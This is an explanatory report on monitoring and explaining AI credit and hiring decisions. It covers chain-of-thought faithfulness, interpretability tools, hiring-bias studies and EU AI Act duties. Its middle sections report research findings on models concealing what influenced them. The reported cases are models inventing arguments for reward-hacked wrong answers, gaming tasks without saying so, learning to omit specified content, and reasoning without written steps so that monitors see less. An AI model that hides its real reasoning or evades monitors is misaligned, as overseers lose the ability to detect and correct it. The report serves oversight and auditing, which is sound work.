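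A judge that shares the assistant's biases is more dangerous, because it hides a real gap. If both models count a career break against an applicant, the judge will approve the assistant's rejections and the dashboard will show no problem. A judge from another developer may help, but models trained on similar text could easily share the same bias. The lender can test for this by deleting the career break from some applications and checking whether the judge's verdicts change. It can test for cruder biases the same way, by padding an answer or, when the judge compares two answers, swapping their order.

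A score may also change only because someone changed the judge. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* conventions include fields for an evaluation's name, label and score. The lender also needs to keep the judge's version and instructions, or it can't tell whether a rise in bad recommendations came from the assistant or from a stricter judge.

### Segments in free text

The lender can compare borrowers with short and long credit histories by sorting a column, but job applications have no such column for career breaks. Some applicants mention a break directly, some leave a gap between two dates, and some describe it as freelance work. Software can easily sort text by length, language or the page it came from, but these differences are rarely the most important ones for fairness.

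The lender could use a language model to tag each application, but mistakes in the tags would shrink the measured gap, as they tend to do with inferred race. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 applicants had a career break. The tagging model finds 450 of them and wrongly tags 380 others, such as people who were self-employed. If the assistant wrongly rejects 20% of people with a break and 5% of everyone else, the lender will measure rates of 13% and 5%, a gap of 8 percentage points instead of 15.

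Software can also group similar traces and then describe what each group has in common, as the Domino tool did with images. An anonymous customer wrote on the AWS Marketplace page in November 2026 that Arize's product had clustered the most frequent problems into clear issues to fix. This is a good way to prioritize repairs, but a fault that affects only 500 people out of 10,000 may never be among the most frequent problems. Basic sorting can also be difficult. Kovacs complained that the interface did not allow filtering by user or feedback.

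With chatbots, the lender also has to choose whether to count answers or conversations. Suppose a customer-service assistant gives ten answers in each of 100 conversations, and 30 of those conversations contain one bad answer. Then 3% of its answers are bad, but 30% of its conversations contain a bad answer. The choice also affects which topic the lender records, because a conversation that begins with a forgotten password may end with a question about missed payments.

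### The claim that a trace supports an explanation

On its AWS Marketplace page, Arize AI tells companies subject to the transparency rules of the EU's AI Act that the chain from the sources an agent consulted, through the reasoning it applied, to the action it took is "the technical basis of an explainability claim". (A later section covers what the law requires.) The trace supports some parts of this chain better than others.

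| Part of the chain | What a full trace establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sources consulted | Which documents the model received | Whether a document affected the answer |
| Reasoning applied | Which reasons the model wrote | Whether those reasons produced the answer |
| Action taken | What the model recommended and which tools it called | Whether it would have treated a similar person the same way |

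The first and last parts of the chain are valuable. A lender can't explain a rejection without knowing which job description the assistant read, and many disputes will be about this kind of fact. The claim goes too far for the middle part, because the trace contains text the model wrote, which may not match the reasoning it applied. If the provider sends customers only a summary of that text, the trace contains only the summary.

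Suppose the lender deletes last year's job description and runs the application again. The assistant still recommends rejection, but now gives the reason that the applicant has too little experience for the role. This reason is questionable because the applicant has 19 months of experience and the job requires 12, though a recruiter might accept it. The model's input also mentioned an 18-month career break, and the trace cannot show whether the break counted against the applicant.

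The lender can find out with an experiment like the direct test for the default model. It copies the application, removes the break, and adjusts the dates so that the applicant still has 19 months of experience. It keeps the instructions and documents the same. Because a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, the lender runs each version 100 times. If the assistant recommends an interview in 20 runs with the break and 65 without it, the break strongly affects the recommendation, whatever reason the model stated.

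A trace that includes the full text makes this test possible because it preserves what the model received. Arize AI offers tools to replay failed requests and to compare runs that passed with runs that failed. The trace can therefore be a basis for an explanation, but the lender has to run the test while the same version of the model is still available. Fixing the random seed does not guarantee the same answer, as OpenTelemetry describes its seed field only as making the same result more likely.

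### How often models mention what influenced them

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is a faithful explanation if it reports what caused the answer. Researchers have tested faithfulness by planting a cause and checking whether the model mentions it.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) follows the design of 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues. The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. One hint was a statement that a Stanford professor had indicated a certain answer, and another was an answer hidden in data attached to the question. Some hints pointed to the right answer and others to a wrong one. If a model answered D without the hint and C with a hint that pointed to C, the hint had probably changed its answer. The researchers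 then checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint.

Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and R1 in 39%. For more troubling hints, such as one saying the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The reasoning that left out the hint was on average substantially longer than the reasoning that included it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

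The researchers then trained Claude on hard mathematics and coding problems, where it would need its written reasoning more. It mentioned hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In another experiment, they rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often made up an argument for the wrong answer instead.

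Suppose that a career break influenced 100 of the lender's 200 rejections, and that the assistant mentions the break in 25% of the cases it influenced and in no others. An auditor would find 25 traces that mention the break. The break also influenced 75 of the other 175 rejections, or 43%. Finding no mention of the break would therefore lower the auditor's estimate of the chance that it influenced a given rejection only slightly, from 50% to 43%.

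Anthropic acknowledges that the study used artificial hints and multiple-choice questions, which the models could answer without writing any reasoning, so the rates may be quite different for real tasks. Both models are also old now.

The ease of the questions seems to matter. Arav Dhoot tested eleven models and confirmed an earlier finding by Emmons and colleagues. The models readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones, but when a hint was useful only after some calculation, they had to write the calculation out. The job-screening assistant would probably behave similarly. It needs written steps or a calculator to add up the months of experience from four overlapping jobs, and either would leave a record, but it can mark someone down for a career break without any steps. The reasoning text is therefore likely to be most informative about the parts of the decision a recruiter could check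 without it, and least informative about prejudice.

### Why written reasoning has become weaker evidence

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before their release. It studies whether people can catch an AI agent doing something it shouldn't, but much of what it measures also bears on whether a model's stated reasoning can serve as an explanation. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind that post, adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

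The clearest change is that models can do more without writing anything down. AISI measured this with mathematics problems, rating each by how long a strong competition-level student would need. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take the student about 40 minutes, while no earlier model AISI tested had got beyond about 6 minutes. These figures come from 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

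A separate test with a wider range of tasks, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, reached a similar result. It estimates that, without written reasoning, Astra succeeds half the time on tasks that are probably 15 to 40 minutes long. The true length could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour, because Astra solved nearly everything in the test. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

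A recruiter can read a job application in a few minutes. Although judging an applicant differs from solving an equation, it seems likely that a model like Astra could reach its recommendation without depending on anything it writes. Its stated reasoning might still be accurate, but the task would not require it to be.

In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues studied what affects two abilities that make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence: solving problems without it and controlling what it contains. They found that models became better at solving problems without written reasoning as their perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text after its initial training, and developers try to minimise it. Some changes to a model's design had the same effect. Reinforcement learning,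 in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, could increase a model's control over its written reasoning, as could training on text written by other models.

Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for what an overseer can learn from the text. But they conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. This is a problem for anyone hoping to wait for a better model, because the better prediction that makes a model more useful also lets it do more without showing it in the text. In the post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link and asks all the leading developers to publish their own figures.

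The second ability, controlling what the reasoning contains, has also changed within the year. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly poor at this, and called it good news. By December AISI had found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, although they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only models that were explicitly instructed to do this, and gave no figures for how often reasoning omits things in ordinary use. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation for Astra, quoted by The Stack, that the model's reasoning contains less evidence of its misbehaviour than before.

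Training can make a model's stated reasoning more or less faithful. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) examines reports that reasoning becomes more faithful early in one kind of reinforcement learning, and finds that this depends strongly on the training data, especially its diversity. Google found the opposite effect in a small experimental run in which the rewards depended partly on the reasoning text. Of the cases in which the model gamed the task, the share it failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run, according to figures from Google's safety document for Gemini 4 Argon quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, that share stayed about the same.

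The lender could cause the same problem on a small scale. Suppose a manager sees the assistant cite an applicant's career break as a concern, and adds an instruction never to give career breaks as a reason. The statement will disappear from the traces, but the break may still lower applicants' chances. If the lender then trains the assistant on examples of acceptable reasons, this will teach the model what to write, but not necessarily how to decide. After any such change, the lender should repeat the test with and without the break, and ignore whether the reasons look better.

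### What stated reasoning is still good for

The reasoning a model writes out still has value. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective at detecting misbehaviour than reading only its actions and answers. *Monitoring Monitorability* found the same in practical settings and described leading models as generally, though not perfectly, monitorable. Longer reasoning was usually more informative. These results predate Astra, so the advantage may have shrunk since, but AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for behaviour that requires long reasoning.

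*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper endorsed by Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever and others, argued that reading models' reasoning is an imperfect and possibly fragile way to monitor them, but worth preserving alongside other methods. It asked developers to consider how their decisions might affect monitorability. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that the 2025 paper was co-written by Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, whose newest model had just revived the debate. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) likewise treats reasoning text as one layer of protection among several.

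The text is most useful to the lender when it contains something bad. If the assistant writes that a woman may soon want maternity leave, the lender should investigate without waiting for proof that the text is faithful. Searching all 10,000 traces for mentions of age, family or career breaks takes little effort and may reveal problems that the replay experiment cannot, because that experiment can only test causes someone already suspects.

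However, the number of mentions doesn't show how many people were affected, because the assistant may leave out an influence, as in the hint experiments, or mention a career break that made no difference to its answer. If the search finds 150 mentions, the lender should rerun a sample of those applications with the break removed. It should do the same with a sample of applications that included a break the assistant didn't mention, which will show how much the search missed.

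A lender would benefit from knowing how faithful a model's reasoning usually is before buying access to it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers publish four indicators, including faithfulness, and let outsiders examine the reasoning. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none discloses all four. Until they do, the lender has to run its own tests on its own task, and repeat them whenever the provider changes the model.

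The lender can also name the database field that holds the reasoning text "reason stated by the model". If the field is called "reason for decision", a manager or auditor who opens it two years later will take the text for the actual reason. The results of any replay tests can go in the field beside it.

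## Looking inside large models to explain or correct decisions

The lender can find out whether a career break affects the assistant's recommendation by rerunning the job application without the break, but only if someone thinks to test it. A tool that identified what the model had relied on would remove the need to guess. SHAP does something like this for the default model's four features, but it works much less well for a language model. Researchers have therefore turned to activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing an input.

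### Scoring the words of a prompt

To use SHAP on a language model, the lender would treat each token of the prompt as a feature. An application of 600 tokens has 2^600 possible subsets of tokens. Even sampling a few thousand of them would mean running a large model a few thousand times for each applicant.

The scores can also mislead, because words change each other's meaning. Suppose an applicant writes that she was "not dismissed" from her last job. The assistant has a 60% chance of recommending an interview if the text contains neither word, 60% if it contains only "not", 20% if it contains only "dismissed", and 60% if it contains both. Averaging each word's effect over the two orders in which the words can be added gives "dismissed" a score of −20 points and "not" a score of +20. A recruiter who saw the score for "dismissed" would think that a dismissal had lowered the applicant's chances,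 although the whole phrase had no effect on them.

SHAP also has to be adapted to the output, because it divides up a single number and a language model produces text one token at a time. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), which studies models that read images and text, extends Shapley scores to longer answers by calculating a separate set for each output token. The extra computing is modest. With a prompt of 600 tokens and an answer of 100, each run processes 700 tokens instead of 600, about 17% more. But the result is a table of 60,000 scores, none of which corresponds to the recommendation as a whole. Each score describes how one input token affected the probability of one output token, given all the output before it.

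A narrower method is enough for some questions. *TokenShapley* (2025) combines Shapley values with a search for matching tokens in a stored copy of the source text. This could help trace the 24-month requirement to last year's job description, but a judgement such as "too little experience" may not match any words in the source. The lender could also restrict the assistant to yes-or-no answers and treat each section of the application as one feature. Six sections have only 64 combinations, although this is then similar to deleting sections and checking whether the answer changes.

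### Probes

A language model processes text in a series of layers. For every token, each layer computes a list of usually several thousand numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses as input. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and returns a score for one concept.

To build a probe, engineers collect texts with and without a concept, run the model on them, record the activations at one layer, and train the probe to tell the two sets apart. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and averages over all the tokens. Since the model computes its activations anyway, running a probe adds almost no computation.

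Google uses probes in its public Gemini products to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the research behind them, which compared probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash with a second language model that read the same requests. The table gives some of the error rates.

| Error | Simple averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor |
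|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests wrongly flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Legitimate security questions wrongly flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long inputs missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks that another model had disguised missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

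The simple probe missed nearly every attack in a long input because it averages over all the tokens, and a short harmful request barely changes the average when it is surrounded by hundreds of thousands of tokens of harmless code. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest result. Using the highest score can cause false alarms, since a long text has many chances to produce a high score by accident. Another probe that used the highest score caught every attack in a long input but wrongly flagged 82% of harmless long inputs.

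The selected probe was over 10,000 times cheaper to run than a language model. Kramár and colleagues got their best results by sending only the uncertain cases, about 8%, to a language model, although the error bars were wide. They also say their techniques do little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a more recent probe that scores every token as the model produces it. In a replay of attacks by the security company Gray Swan, the estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The lower figure counts an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the response, so a product would have to hold back the text until then to get the full benefit.

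The lender could train a probe to detect career breaks, including those that applicants describe as freelance work. That might help it sort applications into groups. But the probe would only show that the activations contain information about the break. The model might not use that information in its recommendation. To find out, the lender would have to change the activations and see whether the recommendation changes.

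### Sparse autoencoders

To use a probe, someone must also name the concept in advance. Sparse autoencoders are meant to produce a list of candidate concepts. They rest on the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by assigning each concept a pattern across many activations, called a direction. This would explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

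A sparse autoencoder approximates the activations for one token as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Training penalizes both errors in the approximation and the use of many directions at once. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of 73,728 directions for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, with 80 to 320 active at a time. After training, a person or a language model reads the texts that activate a direction most strongly and gives the direction a label, such as "legal terminology".

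Researchers usually check how closely the rebuilt activations match the originals. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) points out that this does not directly test whether the directions correspond to meaningful concepts. Korznikov and colleagues tested that with artificial activations, each the sum of about 20 directions from a known set of 3,200. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Yet three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the best recovered 43%. The directions they recovered were almost all among the most common.

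Nobody knows the true directions in real models, so the researchers compared fully trained autoencoders with ones that had some parts fixed at or near random values. The partly fixed autoencoders scored nearly as well on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting known concepts (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on targeted edits (0.73 against 0.72). A fully trained autoencoder may still contain meaningful directions, but a good score on these tests is not much evidence that it does.

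This matters to the lender because career breaks are an uncommon subject. If a dictionary has no direction for them, the most likely reason may be that the autoencoder never learned one, and the model could still be using the concept. An autoencoder may not always be necessary, either. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's own neurons were as sparse as autoencoder features, and traced computations through them directly.

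### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph traces how such features affect one another between a prompt and the next token. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced the version that Anthropic uses. They first train a replacement model, which replaces the layers that process each token separately with features that people can try to label. For a given prompt, they add correction terms so that the replacement's activations and output match the original's exactly. They then calculate each connection's strength by multiplying the source feature's activity by its weight on the target, and delete the weaker connections.

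*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also showed a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. To check the graph, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California. The model then answered "Sacramento".

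This is strong evidence about one sentence. Coverage in general is much patchier:

- Without the correction terms, the largest replacement for an 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts.
- With them, labelled features carried on average 61% of the influence from prompt to output. The rest passed through the corrections, which nobody can interpret.
- When the researchers suppressed one feature and measured the effect on another, the correlation with the graph's prediction was 0.72.
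- Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Other groups have reproduced the method. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, published joint replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library, scored about 0.8 on the same measure as the 0.61 reported above, but this was on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, which are far smaller than the models companies use to screen applicants.

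The biggest gap in the graphs is attention, the part of a model that determines which earlier tokens it draws information from. The graphs treat this selection as fixed. When Ameisen and colleagues asked a model when the Second World War ended and offered three dates, the graph traced the answer "B" to the token "B" but didn't show how the model had picked 1945. An assistant that compares an application with a job description probably depends heavily on attention to find the relevant lines, so its graphs could well leave out the step a recruiter most wants to see.

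Graphs can sometimes expose a false explanation. In one case, Lindsey and colleagues caught Claude working backwards from a target answer and making up an intermediate result to fit. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) builds graphs for selected parts of a model's written reasoning to look for mismatches with its internal computation. But even an experienced reader needs one to two hours to understand a graph, so 10,000 applications a year would take at least 10,000 hours, and most of the graphs might yield little. The lender could justify the effort for a few disputed cases. Finding nothing wrong in them should not reassure it much, since Lindsey and colleagues say there is a significant chance that their method would miss an important problem.

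### Hiring bias that returns with realistic details

Correcting a decision can be easier than explaining it fully. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tried to correct the decisions of language models that choose whether to interview job applicants. They varied the names and pronouns on 111 real résumés from information technology workers to signal race and sex. The qualifications stayed the same, so any difference in interview rates came from those signals.

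Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, from a short reminder of the law to several paragraphs on fair hiring. When the prompt contained little else, the instructions seemed to work, and the differences were close to zero. The researchers then added details a real employer might include: the company's name, the job's location, and text about its culture from the public careers pages of Meta or General Motors. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

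The differences came back, reaching 12 percentage points. Mistral Small 24B's gap between Black and White candidates grew from 2 points to 11. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Deleting the language about diversity from Meta's page left gaps of similar size.

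Small changes to the prompt had effects that were hard to predict. Asking for brief reasoning before the answer removed the racial gap in the Meta setting, but adding the instruction to be selective brought it back. A lender that tested its assistant on a short prompt and added the company's values later could introduce a bias without noticing.

The models' stated reasoning did not reveal this bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and found no mention of either as a factor in its reasoning. In one pair, the model accepted Tamika Williams, writing that her skills from government work were transferable. It rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly for lacking experience at a modern technology company.

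Removing names would not have solved the problem, because gaps of up to 7.6 points remained when the researchers signalled race only through membership of a college's alumni network (two historically Black colleges and two mostly White ones).

### Moving activations to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of four open models, whose weights anyone can download. They did the following at every layer, once for race and once for sex:

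1. Run the model on invented scenarios about people from each of two groups, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its usual spread, and scale the result to a length of 1. This is the direction.
3. Measure how far along the direction each group's average lies, and take the midpoint.
4. When the model reads a real application, measure how far along the direction each token's activations lie, and move them to the midpoint.

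For one direction, the last step is:

new activations = old activations − (position − midpoint) × direction

Suppose each token had only two activations, both with a spread of 1. If the group averages are (8, 6) and (0, 0), their difference has a length of 10, so the direction is (0.8, 0.6). The averages lie at positions 10 and 0 along this direction, and the midpoint is 5. A new token with activations (10, 5) has the position 10 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.6 = 11, which is 6 past the midpoint. Subtracting 6 × (0.8, 0.6) gives (5.2, 1.4), whose position is 5. The subtraction changes the activations only along this direction.

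The cruder edit of setting the position to zero damaged the two Gemma-3 models so badly that they could not give valid answers. Moving it to the midpoint keeps the activations closer to values the model normally produces.

After the edit, the gaps were typically under 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The edit also reduced the gaps that came from college membership, although the directions were calculated from separate scenarios unrelated to those colleges.

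The side effects varied between models. The table gives scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the average share of candidates accepted in the realistic setting.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
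| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the correction of bias, but this can't be the whole reason for Gemma-3 12B. The largest gap they report for any single instruction is 15 points, and closing it by raising the lower group's rate would increase the average by only 7.5 points. The average rose by 13.5 points, so the edited model must have become more lenient towards both groups. An employer would need to check how many people the edited model accepts and whether they are the right ones, which MMLU does not test.

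### What a successful edit establishes

The experiment is better evidence than a probe because it changes the activations and measures the effect on decisions. In these four models, information along the race and sex directions contributed to the gaps. The result for colleges suggests that the models treated a college partly as a sign of race, though a college's name can also signal prestige and region.

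Editing the model does not explain why the assistant rejected any particular person. An edited model could treat Tamika Williams and Todd Baker identically and still reject both for a bad reason, such as a career break or an outdated job requirement. The tests covered only Black and White candidates, men and women, and one line of work, and mostly left out detailed job descriptions. The researchers also describe earlier work by Nguyen and Tan, who erased race information from two smaller models. That reduced bias by only about half and carried over poorly to differently worded prompts, so success with one version of the technique doesn't guarantee success with another.

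Karvonen and Marks also tried to predict bias from models' internals. They counted features related to race or sex in sparse autoencoders, and models with more of these features seemed to become more biased in realistic settings. They drew no strong conclusion because they had few models and many ways to run the analysis. Their attempts to predict which instructions would fail gave inconsistent results.

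### Tests on newer models

Several studies from 2026 measured hiring bias again, and most found it in the same direction. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on Karvonen and Marks's résumés. The reported gaps for race and sex again favoured Black and female candidates but were smaller, between 2.7 and 5.1 percentage points. These gaps come from tests where the models' reasoning rarely mentioned the attribute. The researchers excluded the results of many other tests because the reasoning mentioned it too often, although they counted even a statement that race was not a factor. Stated reasoning therefore sometimes mentions race or sex, although it did not in the 2025 study.

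*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. The oldest, GPT-3.5, favoured White candidates by 2.1 points and men by 1.9. None of the later models significantly favoured White candidates or men. Some favoured Black candidates, by up to 3 points, or women, by up to 5.8. The rest, including GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, had no significant gap for race or sex. This is encouraging, but the prompt contained little about the employer beyond its name and asked for a one-word answer. Karvonen and Marks's models also looked nearly unbiased in simple tests, so the later models could still show a gap in a realistic one.

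An edit designed to correct a model's race and sex bias may leave bias against other groups in place. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations. Models further trained to follow instructions and human norms selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In one open model, the study found that this training had shifted the internal representation of disability towards rejection and those of women and Black candidates away from it.

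The direction of bias can also depend on the question. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) found that models were more likely to hire women, but most recommended paying them less. The study tested old models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the figures may not apply to current ones. Still, a lender that edits a model to equalise interviews should test its salary recommendations separately. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) notes that the results of studies of names in hiring conflict, and that differences in their candidates and designs make it hard to tell whether the models differ.

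These studies measure bias but do not repeat the midpoint edit, so they don't show how well the edit would work on the models of 2026.

### Who can read the activations

A company that pays to use a closed model sends text to the developer's computers and gets text back, so it can't read the model's activations, train a probe on them or edit them. Karvonen and Marks could measure bias in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, but could try their correction only on open models.

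Developers can use these methods on their own models, as Google does, but they choose what to look for. A probe for cyberattacks protects the developer and the public from misuse, but the lender can't use it to learn how the assistant treats career breaks. The lender could ask a developer to build one for career breaks or to edit the model, but it would have to trust the developer's account of the results or check the decisions itself.

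If the lender runs an open model on its own machines, it has full access. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents a free library for running probes in live services. A probe can run alongside the model without delaying the response, or run inline and stop a request before the next token. The lender would still need labelled examples and staff who understand the method. It would also have to rebuild its probes and directions when it changed models, because the same position in the activations means something different in another model.

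A lender using a closed model has to test it from outside, but can still look for causes that its staff do not already suspect. Arcuschin and colleagues used a language model to read a sample of applications and suggest attributes that might affect the decisions. Their software then created versions of each application with and without each attribute and compared the answers, correcting for the number of attributes tested. In simulated loan decisions, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence linked them to a minority religion. When that sentence changed the decision, the model's reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time. The software needed no access to activations, and it also found preferences that earlier manual tests had not covered, such as a preference for formal writing.

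## What the law requires of monitoring and explanation

Whether a lender has to run tests like these, or tell anyone what it finds, depends on where it operates. The European Union's AI Act includes requirements for monitoring and explanation, but the EU has postponed most of the relevant rules until December 2027. In the United States, lenders must still give reasons when they refuse credit. Since July 2026, however, unequal effects no longer make a neutral lending rule discriminatory under the main federal regulation on fair lending.

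### The AI Act's duties and dates

Many of the duties in the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists uses that count as high-risk, including those of the lender's two systems, assessing creditworthiness and screening job applicants. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system, from the deployer, who uses it. A lender that builds its own default model is both.

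| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | A system that can record events automatically throughout its life |
| 13 | Provider | Instructions that let deployers interpret the output and use it properly |
| 14 | Provider | A design that lets people oversee the system and override it |
| 26 | Deployer | Competent overseers, monitoring, keeping logs, and telling people that the system is used on them |
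| 72 | Provider | A plan for monitoring the system after release |
| 86 | Deployer | An explanation for people whom a decision seriously affects |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, delayed Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, these articles now apply from 2 August 2028. EU lawmakers said they made the changes because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

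Lawmakers did not postpone Articles 72 and 86, which are in a different chapter from the postponed rules. The annotated online copy of *Article 86* at artificialintelligenceact.eu gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and lawmakers did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk. If a borrower demands an explanation under Article 86 before December 2027, the lender could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk yet.

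The Act will not apply to a high-risk system that entered service before the new date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities, such as the city of Amsterdam, must comply by August 2030 anyway. A private lender has no such deadline, so a model it has running by November 2027 could stay outside the Act for as long as the design is not significantly changed. This gives a lender that discovers a bias a reason not to rebuild the model. It is unclear whether routine retraining on new data would count as a significant change.

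### Logs and monitoring

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, logs should help people notice when a system becomes risky or changes substantially, and help providers and deployers monitor it. An inference store, which keeps each borrower's features, score and decision, could meet this duty. Statistical profiles like those WhyLabs kept probably could not meet it alone, because nobody can trace an individual decision from them. For the hiring assistant, the lender would need application traces.

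Article 12 does not list the fields that a log must contain for credit or hiring systems. A lender could therefore comply without linking its predictions to repayments or recording applicants' demographic groups, and would then be unable to compare error rates between groups. The appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping* recommends logging inputs, outputs, times, expected outputs and changes made by users. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even detailed system logs are not enough where people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. A hiring log might show that the assistant recommended rejection and a recruiter agreed, but not whether the recruiter had opened the application.

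The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months, but a loan may take years to default. A lender could therefore meet this minimum and still delete the evidence it needed to measure its errors. Regulated financial institutions instead keep their logs under financial services law, which may require a longer period. They also satisfy Article 26's monitoring duty by following financial rules on internal governance, so the article does not itself require them to compare error rates between groups.

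Performance tracing is most useful for complying with Article 72 of the AI Act. In Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the article requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life. A vendor that sells a credit model can't do this alone, because only the lender learns which borrowers defaulted.

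The Commission was going to impose a template for monitoring plans. It will now publish guidance with a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. This change leaves providers more freedom to choose their own segments and measures.

### Explaining the system to its users

The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires a system's instructions to state how accurate the system is and how that accuracy was measured. The instructions must cover the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", and its performance for particular groups only "when appropriate". The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* lists explainability techniques as a direct way to provide the information about outputs. Attributions could help loan officers notice a wrong input, but performance for particular groups has to be determined from measured error rates.

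The duty of human oversight is harder to support with software. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* calls for overseers to interpret the output correctly, taking account of the tools available, and to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. These aims can conflict. In several experiments described earlier, explanations made people accept more of a model's wrong predictions.

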